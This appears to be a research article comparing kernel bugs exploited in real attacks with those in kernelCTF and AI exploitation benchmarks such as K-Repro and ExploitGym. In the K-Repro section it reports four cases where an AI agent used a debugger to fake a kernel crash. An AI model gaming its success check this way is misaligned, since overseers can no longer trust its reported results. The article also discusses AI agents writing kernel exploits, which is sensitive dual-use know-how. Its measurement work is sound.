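*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 100 kernelCTF bugs from 2023 to 2025 by subsystem. Netfilter, the framework that includes nftables, accounts for 34, the rest of networking for 50, and the code that runs eBPF programs for seven. That leaves nine for everything else, so io_uring can account for at most 9% of the bugs, compared with 60% of the earlier submissions. One figure counts bugs and the other counts submissions, but that difference could hardly explain so large a drop.

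Google's switches are probably not the only cause. Developers fix bugs, players follow each other, and new code attracts attention. The order of events also doesn't fully fit that explanation, since nftables stayed on in the COS target and OtterSec's exploit came when the Zer0Con count had reached, or was about to reach, nearly 40. But none of these causes has much to do with what attackers were using against real targets. A benchmark built from Google's submissions in early 2023 would have consisted mostly of io_uring bugs, and one built two years later mostly of networking bugs, even if real attacks had not changed.

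The mix of bugs may be changing again. Recent entries include two bugs in epoll, which programs use to wait for events, and Anand's bug in memory management. These are too few to establish a trend, but they are reason enough that a benchmark should state when its builders collected the bugs.

### K-Repro: from a patch to a crash

Pu and colleagues built K-Repro, an AI agent that tries to reproduce known kernel bugs, and published their results in February 2026. They chose kernelCTF because every bug in it has proved exploitable, while general lists of Linux vulnerabilities include many that nobody has shown how to trigger. KernelCTF has only about 130 bugs from its whole history, whereas Cybernews cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 as of October.

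Of the 116 kernelCTF cases released before 24 November 2025, the researchers kept the 100 whose fix was in mainline and whose vulnerable kernel would start in their virtual machine. For each case, the agent received only the patch, its explanatory message, and a kernel built from the version just before the patch. It could read the source code, write and run test programs, and inspect the running kernel with a debugger, but it had no internet access. An attacker who works from a newly published patch starts with much the same information.

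K-Repro succeeds if its program crashes the kernel. The test kernel includes a tool that stops the machine as soon as it detects a memory error. An automated script accepted any kernel crash, and the researchers also checked the successes from the stronger model's main run by hand. They found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash and counted them as failures.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs in its first run and 52 in its second. Repeated attempts brought the total to 64, and further runs added nothing. The smaller GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 47. On average, an attempt by Codex Max took 19 minutes and cost about $4, so an attacker could afford to try every new kernel patch that looked promising.

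The stronger model reproduced only 7 of 24 race conditions but 49 of the other 76 bugs, so the share of race conditions in a benchmark strongly affects the score. Its success rate did not clearly differ by subsystem, but the two groups outside networking had only seven and nine cases, so a real weakness in one of them could easily have gone unnoticed.

Memorisation doesn't appear to explain the results. The stronger model reproduced 59% of the bugs patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a gap that could be due to chance. The explanatory messages helped much more, and the first-run score fell from 56 to 39 when the researchers removed them. In the failures they examined in detail, the agent had most often misunderstood the cause of the bug, sometimes because the patch pointed to the wrong object.

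Pu and colleagues also tested the models on 85 bugs from syzbot, Google's service that feeds the Linux kernel automatically generated inputs and reports the crashes. The stronger model reproduced 57 of the bugs, or 67%. Syzbot covers the whole kernel, including parts that an ordinary user cannot reach, and by design favours bugs that automated testing can trigger. It can discover only three of the 100 kernelCTF bugs. A benchmark that mixes the two sources therefore combines two almost entirely different sets of bugs.

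### ExploitGym: from a crash to control

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, draws its 193 kernel tasks from both kernelCTF and syzbot. An agent starts roughly where K-Repro finishes, with a program that already triggers the bug. It also gets a description of the bug, the source code and a running target, but by default not the patch. For kernelCTF bugs, people working with an AI agent made the starting program by cutting the published exploit down to the part that triggers the fault, and they removed the exploitation details from the description. For syzbot bugs, the starting program is the crash program from the report.

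The target closely follows kernelCTF. The agent works as a restricted user in a virtual machine and has to retrieve a flag that it can reach only by taking control of the kernel. Administrator powers inside a user namespace are not enough. A second AI system then checks that the agent used the supplied bug and did not reproduce a known public exploit.

Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task. The researchers first ran every task with KASLR off and user namespaces available. They then repeated only the solved tasks with KASLR on and user namespaces unavailable.

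| Model | Solved, defences off | Share of 193 tasks | Still solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 11% | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0.5% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved none. These figures are from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is not secure. Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall, and with six hours per task, it was still adding successes well after the second hour. It also had extra instructions that the other models lacked. However, its main results relied on a single AI judge, Claude. In a comparison with human reviewers, Claude wrongly credited 2 of 58 attempts to the intended bug, while the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. One or two such errors would matter in a score of 12.

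KASLR makes an exploit harder to write, but blocking user namespaces can make the bug impossible to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes a traffic-control bug from July 2026 that an ordinary user can exploit only with user namespaces available. If a task has a bug like that, even a skilled agent will fail with the namespaces blocked unless it finds another way in. Wang and colleagues report the two defences together, so some of the drop from 22 to 8 may reflect the kind of bugs in the set. The researchers also did not repeat the failed tasks with the defences on, so the 8 shows how many of the 22 successes survived and is not a full second score out of 193.

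Wang and colleagues do not say how many tasks came from each source, but the size of kernelCTF limits how many it could have supplied. In July 2026, two months after ExploitGym appeared, Chung counted roughly 130 vulnerabilities exploited in kernelCTF. If each task has its own bug, at least 60 or so tasks, nearly a third of the total, must have come from syzbot.

This matters for the success rate because syzbot bugs come with proof of a crash but no proof that anyone can exploit them. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. If kernelCTF supplied 130 tasks and all 22 of GPT-5.5's successes, the model's success rate on bugs known to be exploitable would be 17%, not 11%. The rate could be higher if kernelCTF supplied fewer tasks, or lower if some successes were on syzbot bugs. Publishing the score for each source would show the actual rate.

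Adding syzbot reports probably makes the tasks more varied by component, but it still leaves out bugs in phone chip makers' drivers. Wang and colleagues took only syzbot reports for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, whereas nearly all phones have Arm processors.

The scores from K-Repro and ExploitGym cannot be compared directly. K-Repro's 56% is the success rate for crashing the kernel, while ExploitGym's 11% is for taking control of it, and the two studies used different models and bugs. KEX-bench tests a stage between these two, in which the agent must produce an exploit primitive. All three benchmarks use public Linux bugs, so even if their scores agreed, that would not show that the results apply to components missing from all three.

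### When AI systems supply the bugs

Several kernel results since May 2026 are individual cases instead of benchmark scores. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Anthropic had exploited a use-after-free in Linux's TCP code to run commands as root on servers that use the Multipath TCP extension. XBOW's system did most of the work of finding and exploiting a bug in mainframe code. Such cases show that AI developers and security companies are now producing serious kernel exploits. No success rate can be calculated from them because nobody has reported how many attempts failed.

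AI systems have also begun to influence what enters kernelCTF. According to Chung, a single change to epoll in 2023 introduced two race conditions. Anthropic's Mythos found one of them, the maintainers fixed it, and an independent researcher then submitted an exploit for it to kernelCTF. A future benchmark could easily include that bug, and would then be testing AI agents on a bug that an AI model had found.

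If many entries arrive this way, the collection will lean towards bugs that AI systems are good at finding, and scores may rise for that reason alone. Mythos missed the other epoll race, Bad Epoll. Chung suggests this was because the narrow timing window made the bug hard to imagine and the kernel's memory-error detector usually gave no warning. For now the collection includes both bugs found by AI systems and bugs found by people, and a benchmark that recorded which found each bug could report separate scores for the two groups.

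## Turning both collections into comparable records

A kernelCTF entry comes with a working exploit and a write-up, whereas a row in Google's tracking sheet may contain little more than a CVE number, a product and some links. To compare them, a researcher has to rewrite both as records with the same fields. Several choices in this process can change the result, so the researcher should set the rules before counting anything.

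### Vulnerabilities, exploits or chains

The unit of counting can be a vulnerability, an exploit or a whole chain. Jurczyk and Glazunov, two Project Zero researchers, analysed a chain used against Windows users. On Windows 8.1 and earlier, the attackers needed a bug in Chrome's renderer and two kernel bugs in a font driver. A single exploit used both font bugs. The Android chain that Charrier and colleagues describe also combined three vulnerabilities, but only one was in the kernel. The two attacks therefore count equally if the unit is a chain, but the Windows attack counts twice as much if the unit is a kernel vulnerability.

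A count of chains can also include the same bug more than once. Jin (2022) reports in *A deep dive into an in-the-wild Android exploit* that a surveillance vendor named Wintego combined one Linux kernel bug, CVE-2021-0920, with exploits for both Chrome and Samsung's browser. If each browser had its own chain, the kernel bug would be counted twice.

Counting exploits instead of vulnerabilities can distort the bounty records. Google's *Kernel Exploits Recipes Notebook* summarises entries to kCTF, the predecessor of kernelCTF. The exploits numbered 1 to 15 use only 11 vulnerabilities. Two of the 11 (18%) give access outside the bounds of a buffer, but five of the 15 exploits (33%) use those two. Counting exploits therefore makes out-of-bounds bugs look almost twice as common.

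The vulnerability is the best unit for comparing components and bug classes, because both collections identify bugs by CVE number. Exploitation methods can vary even for the same bug, since two people can exploit it in different ways. A workable arrangement is one row per vulnerability, with a linked row for each exploit and a label for the chain it came from.

### What counts as kernel code

The next step is to remove bugs outside the kernel. Whether a bug is in the kernel can depend on the Windows version attacked. Windows 8.1 and earlier parsed an old font format in a kernel driver, but in Windows 10 Microsoft moved that code into a restricted process outside the kernel. The exploit that Jurczyk and Glazunov analysed supported Windows Vista to 8.1, so both font bugs remain in the collection. On Windows 10, the same attackers used CVE-2020-1027 for the same purpose. This is a bug in CSRSS,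 a system process with very high privileges. Filtering on the phrase "elevation of privilege" would keep the bug, but it should be removed because CSRSS runs outside the kernel.

Product names can also be ambiguous. "Mali" can refer to Arm's kernel driver or to the graphics library that runs in ordinary programs, so the coder has to check which one contains the bug.

A bug can also be in the shared kernel source and still be harmless on most machines. *CVE-2025-38352 (Part 1)* (2025) examines a flaw in the kernel's CPU timers that attackers used against Android. A build setting that is on by default for 64-bit Arm and x86 processors blocks it, so only 32-bit Android devices are exploitable. The analyst had to change kernelCTF's LTS configuration before the bug would work, so no player could have submitted it against that target, even though it is a mainline kernel bug. The record therefore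 needs to list the configurations in which a bug is exploitable.

### The coding sheet

The coding sheet below has one line for each feature of a bug. Researchers would also record the CVE numbers, the commit (source code change) that fixed the bug, and the relevant dates.

| Field | What the coder enters | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The system attacked, or the build a bounty entry beat | Ignore other systems that merely contain the bug |
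| Component | The subsystem or driver with the faulty code | Use the source file if it is public |
| Code origin | Mainline or vendor | Android's use of a file does not make it vendor code |
| Bug class: cause | The programming mistake | Choose the mistake that the patch corrects |
| Bug class: effect | The first breach of memory safety or permissions | Ignore later steps of the exploit |
| Starting privilege | The least access from which an attacker can reach the bug | List user namespaces separately |
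| Primitive gained | The first useful capability | Say whether it follows from the bug or from an exploit |
| Mitigations faced | Defences active on the target | Include those the exploit did not need to defeat |
| Exploitation method | A category from a published classification | Use only the exploit that the record is about |
| Evidence quality | Public exploit, private sample, second-hand account, or no sample | Grade the evidence for the method, not for the bug |

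Starting privilege needs the separate entry because an exploit described as "unprivileged" may still work only under certain conditions. According to Calif's *A Race Within A Race*, an unprivileged attacker needs only one network capability to use a kernelCTF exploit of CVE-2025-38617, a bug in packet sockets. But an ordinary user can get that capability only where user namespaces are available.

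The evidence grade matters most for the methods. Project Zero's *CVE-2021-0920* has "N/A" in the exploit sample field but "Yes" in the field for whether the analyst had access to one. The sample was private, but the analyst had seen it, so a coder who read only the first field would grade the evidence too low. For CVE-2019-1458, a Windows bug, the analyst had no sample and took the method from Kaspersky, whose researchers had found the exploit in use. A second-hand account like this is much better evidence than a guess from the patch.

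Any field can also take the value "not published", which does not mean "not used". Suppose a collection has 20 zero-days, the method is public for eight, and four of those eight used a particular technique. The technique's share is 50% of the known cases. Counting the 12 unknown cases as "no" would give 20%, but the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. KernelCTF entries have few such gaps because Google pays only for published exploits. The mistake would therefore lower the figures for attackers and barely change those for bounty hunters, which would look like a real difference in technique.

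"None needed" is a separate value from an empty field because it is a finding about the attack, and it requires evidence. For example, Jurczyk and Glazunov found that the font exploit did not have to bypass address randomisation on Windows 8 and earlier.

### Why CWE labels mislead

Vulnerability databases usually tag a bug with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. The list has entries for both causes and effects, and a bug may be tagged with either. Tallying the tags would be the quickest way to compare bug classes, but it could mix causes with effects.

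| Bug | CWE tag | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-22706, Mali driver | 119, buffer errors | Missing permission check | Write access to read-only memory |
| CVE-2021-22600, packet sockets | 415, double free | Type confusion | Double free |
| CVE-2025-38352, CPU timers | 367, a race between a check and its use | Race condition | Use-after-free |
| CVE-2026-46242, Bad Epoll | 416, use-after-free; 362, race condition | Race condition | Use-after-free |

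The timer bug and Bad Epoll follow the same pattern, a race that ends in a use-after-free. Intruder's *CVE-2025-38352* tags the timer bug only as a race, while the security company Corgea gives Bad Epoll two tags, with use-after-free first. A script that reads the first tag would put one bug under races and the other under use-after-free. Since attackers used the timer bug and a player submitted Bad Epoll to kernelCTF, the script would report a false difference between the collections.

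The tag on the Mali bug is wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-22706* (2022), a page by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, tags the bug as access outside the bounds of a buffer. Horn's root-cause analysis, *CVE-2022-22706 / CVE-2021-39793*, classes it as broken access control and describes nothing that involves a buffer's bounds. A tally of tags would therefore count a permission error as memory corruption.

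For CVE-2021-22600, Cybersecurity Help's *Double Free in Linux kernel* (2022) gives the effect, a double free, while Google's notebook gives the cause, type confusion, in which code treats one kind of data as another. Even a full description can leave the choice of label open. For a single nftables bug, the summary in CERT.dk's *CVE-2024-1086 (GCVE-0-2024-1086)* (2024) lists a use-after-free, a double free and the faulty check behind them, and a coder could defend any of the three.

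A better approach is to record "cause" and "consequence" in separate fields, as Google's notebook does, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other. Nine of the notebook's first 11 vulnerabilities have the same consequence, a use of memory at the wrong time, but their causes include type confusions, races, reference-count errors and an integer overflow. Another integer overflow in the notebook leads to an out-of-bounds write.

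Even so, the notebook lists "use after free" as part of one bug's cause. KernelCTF's rules have the same problem, because Google asks players for the cause of a bug and offers use-after-free, buffer overflow and race condition as examples. The sample title in those rules is more useful because it describes a "refcount issue leading to UAF", which gives both the cause and the resulting memory error. Coders should keep the source's wording in a notes column so that others can reclassify the bug later.

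### Three worked records

The following records cover two bugs from real attacks and one from kernelCTF. The kernelCTF bug, Bad Epoll, is a useful choice because it is in the same component as CVE-2021-1048.

| Field | CVE-2021-1048 | CVE-2022-22706 | CVE-2026-46242 (Bad Epoll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Real attacks | Real attacks | kernelCTF |
| Platform | Android | Android | LTS build 6.12.67 and a COS 121 build |
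| Component | epoll | Mali graphics driver | epoll |
| Code origin | Mainline | Vendor (Arm) | Mainline |
| Cause | Reference-count error | Missing permission check | Race condition |
| Effect | Use-after-free | Write access to read-only memory | Use-after-free |
| Starting privilege | Ordinary process (inferred) | Ordinary process | Ordinary process, no user namespace (inferred) |
| Primitive gained | Not published | Writing to read-only pages (from the bug) | Writing to released memory; releasing an object into the wrong pool (from the bug) |
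| Mitigations faced | Not published | Not published | KASLR (inferred); not Google's experimental defences |
| Exploitation method | Not published | Not published | Published, not yet classified |
| Evidence quality | No sample | No sample | Public exploit |
| Patch date | Mainline September 2020; Android November 2021 | March 2022 (Pixel) | 2026 |

CVE-2021-1048 is a mistake in how epoll tracks open files. The kernel counts the references to each file and destroys the file's record when the count reaches zero. Horn, in *CVE-2021-1048*, explains that one epoll function added a reference without making sure that the count was still above zero, so it could hold a file that the kernel was already destroying. The patch substitutes a call that is safe when the count is zero, so the cause recorded here is a reference-count error. Horn labels it "object state confusion leading to use-after-free",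 while Red Hat's *CVE-2021-1048* gives only the use-after-free.

The platform is Android, because attacks were seen only on Android devices, but the code origin is mainline, because the bug was in the mainline kernel. Horn's entry in the date field begins "it's complicated". Kernel developers introduced the bug in August 2020 while fixing another one, and repaired it within about three weeks. In December 2020, Google required Android vendors to adopt the fix that had introduced the bug, but it did not list the repair until November 2021. Vendors that copied only the listed fixes left their phones vulnerable for almost a year. Horn had no exploit to study, so the fields for the attackers' technique are marked "not published". The starting privilege is inferred from Bad Epoll, a bug in the same component that an unprivileged process can reach.

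For the Mali record, the coder can learn more from the bug itself. The driver lets programs share memory with the graphics chip, and it keeps separate write permissions for the chip and the main processor. When it prepared some shared memory, it checked only the chip's permission, so a program could gain write access to memory it was only allowed to read. The coder can enter that primitive without an exploit sample, because it follows from the missing check. How the attackers used it remains unknown. STAR Labs' *Mali-cious Intent* (2025) presents a later exploit for the same bug, but it only shows what researchers could do three years on, so the method field has to stay as it is.

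Bad Epoll arises when a program closes two epoll objects at the same time and one of them is monitoring the other. According to *CVE-2026-46242* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the kernel then writes to memory it has already freed, and an attacker can make it return an object to the wrong pool of memory. Corgea lists the builds the exploit worked on.

The two inferred values come from the size of the reward. If the older rates still applied, Google paid every LTS bonus and the full COS amount, so the exploit needed neither a user namespace nor a kernel address supplied by Google. The exploit code is public, so a coder can classify the method once the categories are settled. Until then, the label "published, not yet classified" distinguishes it from the missing values in the other two records.

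### Checking the coders against each other

People will differ in how they apply labels such as "reference-count error" or "inferred", so two people should independently code every record in both collections. If one coded only the attacks and the other only kernelCTF, a difference in their coding habits would look like a difference between the bugs.

The simplest check is the percentage of records on which they agree, but chance alone can make this high when most records fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If *a* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

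Suppose two coders sort 50 bugs into memory errors and logic flaws, and each calls 45 of them memory errors. They agree on 41 memory errors and one logic flaw, which is 84% of the bugs. But coders labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is only 0.11 because the coders hardly agree on what counts as a logic flaw.

The coders should report kappa separately for each field, because they may agree on platform but disagree on cause. They should calculate it before they discuss their differences. If kappa is low for a field, they can merge the categories they confuse, or write a clearer rule and code that field again in both collections.

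### Dates, duplicates and bugs in both collections

A fair comparison uses bugs from the same period, but the best-documented sources do not overlap. The tracking sheet is reliable up to the end of 2022, and Google launched kernelCTF in June 2023 (Google, 2023). A researcher can compare the sheet's last two years with exploits from kCTF, which gives a complete list of attacks, but the bounty entries predate those in today's benchmarks. The researcher can also compare kernelCTF with zero-days since mid-2023, but has to collect those zero-days from vendors' advisories. The second comparison is more relevant to current benchmarks, and the first is a useful check on it. Pooling all years would be risky because kernelCTF players moved quickly from io_uring to networking code.

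The choice of date also matters because a bug's first known exploit and its patch can be months apart. Jin dates the earliest captured sample of the CVE-2021-0920 exploit to November 2020, a year before the fix. In Google's notebook, a player exploited CVE-2022-29581 in December 2021, about three and a half months before the patch. The first exploit of CVE-2021-4154 came five months after its patch. The patch date is the most practical choice because both collections usually have it. For Android, the record should use the date of the Android fix and list the date of the mainline fix in a second column.

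To remove duplicates, researchers can start from Google's kernelCTF rule, which counts bugs fixed by the same commit as one. Entries that exploit the same bug on several targets, or with a new technique, then count as a single vulnerability. The two race conditions that one 2023 commit introduced into epoll still count separately because they have separate fixes.

The rule works less well for vendor code. Horn notes that Arm usually publishes its driver only as complete releases, so there may be no individual commits to compare. Treating a whole release as one fix would merge unrelated bugs, so the coder has to compare causes instead. CVE-2022-22706 and CVE-2021-39793 identify the same Mali bug and need one record. CVE-2021-28664 is the same mistake in a second copy of the code, and Arm fixed that copy about ten months earlier. It should keep its own record, but the two records should share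 a family label so that the researcher can test whether merging related records changes the result.

Finally, the researcher should look for bugs that appear in both collections, matching them by CVE number and then by fixing commit. CVE-2021-22600 shows why the definition of each collection matters. Linux developers patched it on 15 December 2021, and Google's notebook records a kCTF exploit on 5 January 2022. inTheWild's *CVE-2021-22600* dates the first report of exploitation in the wild to 7 March. The Hacker News' *Android Kernel Vulnerability* (2022) quotes Google's May Android bulletin, which mentions signs of "limited, targeted exploitation" but gives no details of the attacks. There is no evidence that the attackers copied the kCTF exploit.

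Strictly speaking, this bug was an N-day when the reports appeared, though Google has counted similar Android cases as zero-days. It also falls outside any window that begins with kernelCTF. If it qualifies for both collections under the researcher's rules, it should stay in both, because deleting shared bugs would make the collections look less alike than they are.

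## Comparing the parts of the kernel that are attacked

The kernel bugs in Google's records of real attacks are mostly in drivers supplied by phone and chip makers, while those in kernelCTF and the benchmarks that draw on it are mostly in Linux's networking code. The difference remains under several ways of counting, but much of it exists because the attack records cover phones and kernelCTF covers servers.

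### Eleven bugs from attacks

Of the 70 root-cause analyses in the November 2025 copy of Project Zero's list, 11 concern a Linux or Android kernel. This count is provisional because it relies on the titles in an unofficial copy, though individual analyses confirm the component for seven of the 11. The count excludes two other Android entries whose bugs are outside the kernel, one in Samsung's clipboard service and one in Android's framework code.

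| Group | Bugs | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics drivers (5) | CVE-2021-1905, CVE-2023-33106, CVE-2023-33107 | Driver for Qualcomm's Adreno chips |
| | CVE-2022-22706, CVE-2023-4211 | Driver for Arm's Mali chips |
| Samsung code (3) | CVE-2021-25369 | Samsung's kernel log |
| | CVE-2022-22265 | Driver for the neural processing unit, which speeds up AI calculations |
| | CVE-2024-44068 | Driver for hardware that scales images and decodes JPEG files |
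| Mainline (3) | CVE-2019-2215 | Binder, which carries messages between Android processes |
| | CVE-2021-0920 | Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine |
| | CVE-2021-1048 | epoll |

The table sorts each bug by the code that contains it, but an exploit may also need other code. Stone found that the exploit chain that used the Samsung log bug also relied on the Mali driver and a display driver, both in versions specific to Samsung phones with Exynos chips. That exploit would not have worked on a phone without those drivers, even if the phone had the same log bug.

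### The same count for benchmark and bounty bugs

Jang and colleagues list the affected part of the kernel for each of the 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench. Eight are in netfilter, four in traffic control and four in BPF, the code that runs eBPF programs. The other four are in file-system code, a notification queue, the client for Windows-style file sharing, and performance monitoring.

Google doesn't appear to have published a full breakdown of kernelCTF bugs by component. The closest substitute is the set of 100 kernelCTF bugs from 2023 to 2025 that Pu and colleagues sorted by subsystem for K-Repro.

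| Component | RCAs (11) | KEX-bench (20) | kernelCTF (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone graphics drivers | 5 (45%) | 0 | 0 |
| Other vendor code | 3 (27%) | 0 | 0 |
| Netfilter | 0 | 8 (40%) | 34 (34%) |
| Other networking | 1 (9%) | 4 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| BPF | 0 | 4 (20%) | 7 (7%) |
| Other mainline code | 2 (18%) | 4 (20%) | 9 (9%) |

The kernelCTF column shows zeros for vendor code because Pu and colleagues kept only bugs fixed in mainline.

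With these six rows, the total variation distance from the RCAs is 0.73 for KEX-bench and 0.82 for kernelCTF, where 1 means no overlap. KEX-bench and kernelCTF are only 0.30 apart. The 0.73 overstates how similar KEX-bench is to the RCAs, because their overlap comes entirely from the two broad rows, "other networking" and "other mainline code". The first groups Unix sockets with traffic control, which have little in common beyond being network code. If every component had its own row, KEX-bench and the RCAs would have no components in common, and the distance would be 1.

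Sorting bugs by source directory would create a similar false match. The kernel's file-system directory contains both the epoll code and the code with CVE-2022-0185, the first bug on the KEX-bench list, though the two have unrelated functions.

The imbalance in KEX-bench is slightly greater by task than by bug, because some bugs are used in two or three tasks. Netfilter accounts for 40% of the bugs but 12 of the 25 Linux tasks (48%). Being good at netfilter therefore raises a model's overall score more than the 40% share suggests.

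### Kernel cases without an analysis

The RCAs underrepresent graphics drivers, at least for 2021. In the review of that year, Stone counted seven Android zero-days, all in the kernel. Three were in the Adreno graphics driver, two in the Mali graphics driver and two in mainline code. Project Zero's list has RCAs for both mainline bugs but for only one of the five graphics bugs.

Besides those four missing graphics bugs, other sources describe at least six kernel bugs that attackers used and that have no RCA:

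- CVE-2023-26083 in the Mali driver and CVE-2023-0266 in ALSA, Linux's sound system. Jenkins (2023), a Project Zero researcher, analysed both as parts of a chain against Samsung phones that Google discovered in December 2022.
- CVE-2023-33063 and CVE-2022-22071 in Qualcomm's code for its digital signal processor (DSP), a separate processor for audio and similar work. Zero Day Engineering, a training company, lists them with the two Adreno bugs from October 2023. The older number suggests that CVE-2022-22071 may already have been an N-day by then.
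- Another bug in a Qualcomm DSP driver, from 2024. Google received crash logs that an exploit had left behind, and the search for their cause turned up six vulnerabilities in the driver in two and a half months. According to Jenkins (2024), attackers were already using one of the six.
- CVE-2025-38352 in the mainline code for CPU timers, from the Android chain that Charrier and colleagues describe.

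Adding all ten cases nearly doubles the collection.

| | RCAs only | With the ten other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics drivers | 5 (45%) | 10 (48%) |
| Other vendor code | 3 (27%) | 6 (29%) |
| Mainline | 3 (27%) | 5 (24%) |
| Total | 11 | 21 |

The shares barely change, and none of the 21 bugs is in netfilter, traffic control or io_uring. The longer list is also incomplete, but it reduces the chance that the pattern comes from how Project Zero chose its cases.

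Attackers reportedly exploited four other bugs: CVE-2024-36971 in network routing, CVE-2024-53104 in a USB camera driver, CVE-2024-53197 in a USB audio driver, and CVE-2024-4610 in the Mali driver. The table omits them because a bug should count only after someone has checked the vendor's statement about its exploitation. If all four qualified, mainline's share would rise to 8 of 25, or 32%, but there would still be no bugs in netfilter, traffic control or io_uring. The two USB bugs would also add a kind of attack missing from the 21 cases, in which the attacker plugs a device into the phone.

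Separate evidence indicates that CVE-2024-36971 can be exploited from an app. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether an AI agent could turn public Linux patches into Android exploits. Their agent triggered this bug from an ordinary app and built a working exploit, though it succeeded in only 30% of repeated trials. This shows that an attacker could have used the bug on a phone, but it doesn't show that any attacker did.

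Shehada and Qian mention GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499). Someone published an account of how to exploit it on Android 62 days before fixed firmware reached Pixel phones. A public exploit makes attacks easier but doesn't show that any occurred, so on that evidence GhostLock should not be counted among the zero-days exploited in the wild in 2026.

Vendors' bulletins are an imperfect guide for extending the list. Of the 17 bugs that Shehada and Qian's agent exploited, only three had appeared in Android's security bulletins by October 2026. If attackers used one of the other 14, the bulletins would not show it. Charrier and colleagues count 41 zero-days in mobile operating systems from 2023 to 2025. That count includes iPhone bugs and bugs outside the kernel, but it is large enough that there may be more Android kernel cases from those years than the ones named.

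### Why attackers choose graphics drivers

Stone attributes the concentration in 2021 to the fragmented Android market. Phones run many different kernel versions, and manufacturers make their own changes, so for most parts of the kernel an attacker has to maintain many exploits to cover a good share of devices. Graphics chips vary much less. Most Android phones had either an Adreno or a Mali chip, so two exploits could cover most of the market.

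If this explanation is right, attackers should need bugs in both drivers, and the record is consistent with that. GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* (2023) counted six graphics-driver bugs exploited in the wild by January 2023, three for each chip family. The tally above adds four from 2023, two for each family, which makes five each. The bugs come from different attackers, so the even split is weak evidence about any one attacker, but a market with customers for both kinds of phone would produce the same pattern.

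An exploit for a mainline bug may not work on every phone, even though every phone shares the mainline code. Stone was told that the Binder exploit, which the spyware company NSO was said to have, worked on Google's Pixel 1 and 2 but not on its Pixel 3 or 3a.

In a conference talk, Maar, who studies Android kernel security, lists three reasons to attack graphics drivers: there are only a few suppliers, untrusted apps can use the drivers, and the code is complex. Much of the complexity comes from sharing memory between apps and the graphics chip. Maar counts four suppliers, while Stone mentions two, so a pair of exploits no longer covers every new phone, though it may still cover most phones in use.

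Slow patching also keeps exploits for vendor drivers working longer. Arm released a fix for CVE-2022-22706 in January 2022, when the bug was already publicly marked as exploited. Google found attackers still using it against Samsung phones 11 months later, and Android's bulletin did not include the fix until June 2023. *The Doom of Device Drivers* finds the same problem across device makers, with highly critical known bugs leaving more than 59% of the analysed devices open to attack.

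Market coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the 11 RCA bugs are in Samsung code, where an exploit works only on certain Samsung models. A spyware vendor's customer may care about one person's phone rather than the whole market. Samsung also sells enough phones to make exploits for its devices worth having.

Defenders may also find more graphics-driver exploits because they know these drivers best. Jenkins (2024) noted that researchers had studied graphics drivers extensively, both in public work and in real attacks, while drivers for other chip components might get less scrutiny. The six vulnerabilities in the DSP driver were found only because an exploit had crashed phones and left logs. Exploits for such drivers may be missing from the record if they never cause a crash.

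However, Stone points to three researchers, Guang Gong, Man Yue Mo and Ben Hawkes, who built complete demonstration chains against Android and also all used the graphics driver to take over the kernel. Detection bias cannot explain their choice, although they may have influenced each other. KernelCTF players are also independent researchers, but they mostly choose networking code. So whether the target is a phone or a server probably explains the difference better than who is attacking.

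### What an app can reach and what a server user can reach

An attacker can use a kernel bug to gain privileges only if their process can make the kernel run the faulty code. Phones and servers expose different kernel code to unprivileged processes.

On Android, each app runs as a separate Linux user with few rights. A policy system called SELinux controls which files and devices each kind of process may open, and another filter limits which requests the app can make to the kernel. But Android has to leave open the parts of the kernel that apps need. An app needs the graphics driver to draw on the screen and Binder to communicate with the rest of the system. Unix sockets and epoll are basic services that ordinary programs use all the time. The three mainline components in the RCAs are therefore hard to block.

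According to the information Stone received, the Binder bug was reachable even from inside Chrome's sandbox. Jin reports that attackers used CVE-2021-0920, the Unix-socket bug, both to escape the browser's sandbox and to gain higher privileges. A kernel bug that is reachable from inside the sandbox can reduce the number of exploits an attacker needs.

Many Linux servers let an ordinary user create a user namespace and, inside it, write packet-filtering rules and configure packet scheduling. The settings affect only the namespace, but the shared kernel processes them, so the user can reach bugs in netfilter and traffic control. An ordinary Android app does not get these network-administration privileges, so it largely cannot reach the code where most kernelCTF bugs are found.

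The io_uring subsystem is different because a program doesn't need a namespace to use it. Isosceles' *What is a "good" Linux Kernel bug?*, a post from around the time kernelCTF began, observed that most work on io_uring exploits had been on servers, but it also mentioned a conference talk about using io_uring to take over Android phones. So io_uring's absence from the attack records doesn't mean that attackers could never have used it on a phone.

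Shehada and Qian measured how few Linux bugs an Android app can reach. They started with every Linux kernel CVE published from January 2024 to September 2026 whose patch they could collect, then narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel CVEs collected | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary app might reach | 1,233 |
| May corrupt memory or leak data | 612 |
| Present in a chosen Android kernel and apparently reachable | 152 |
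| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |

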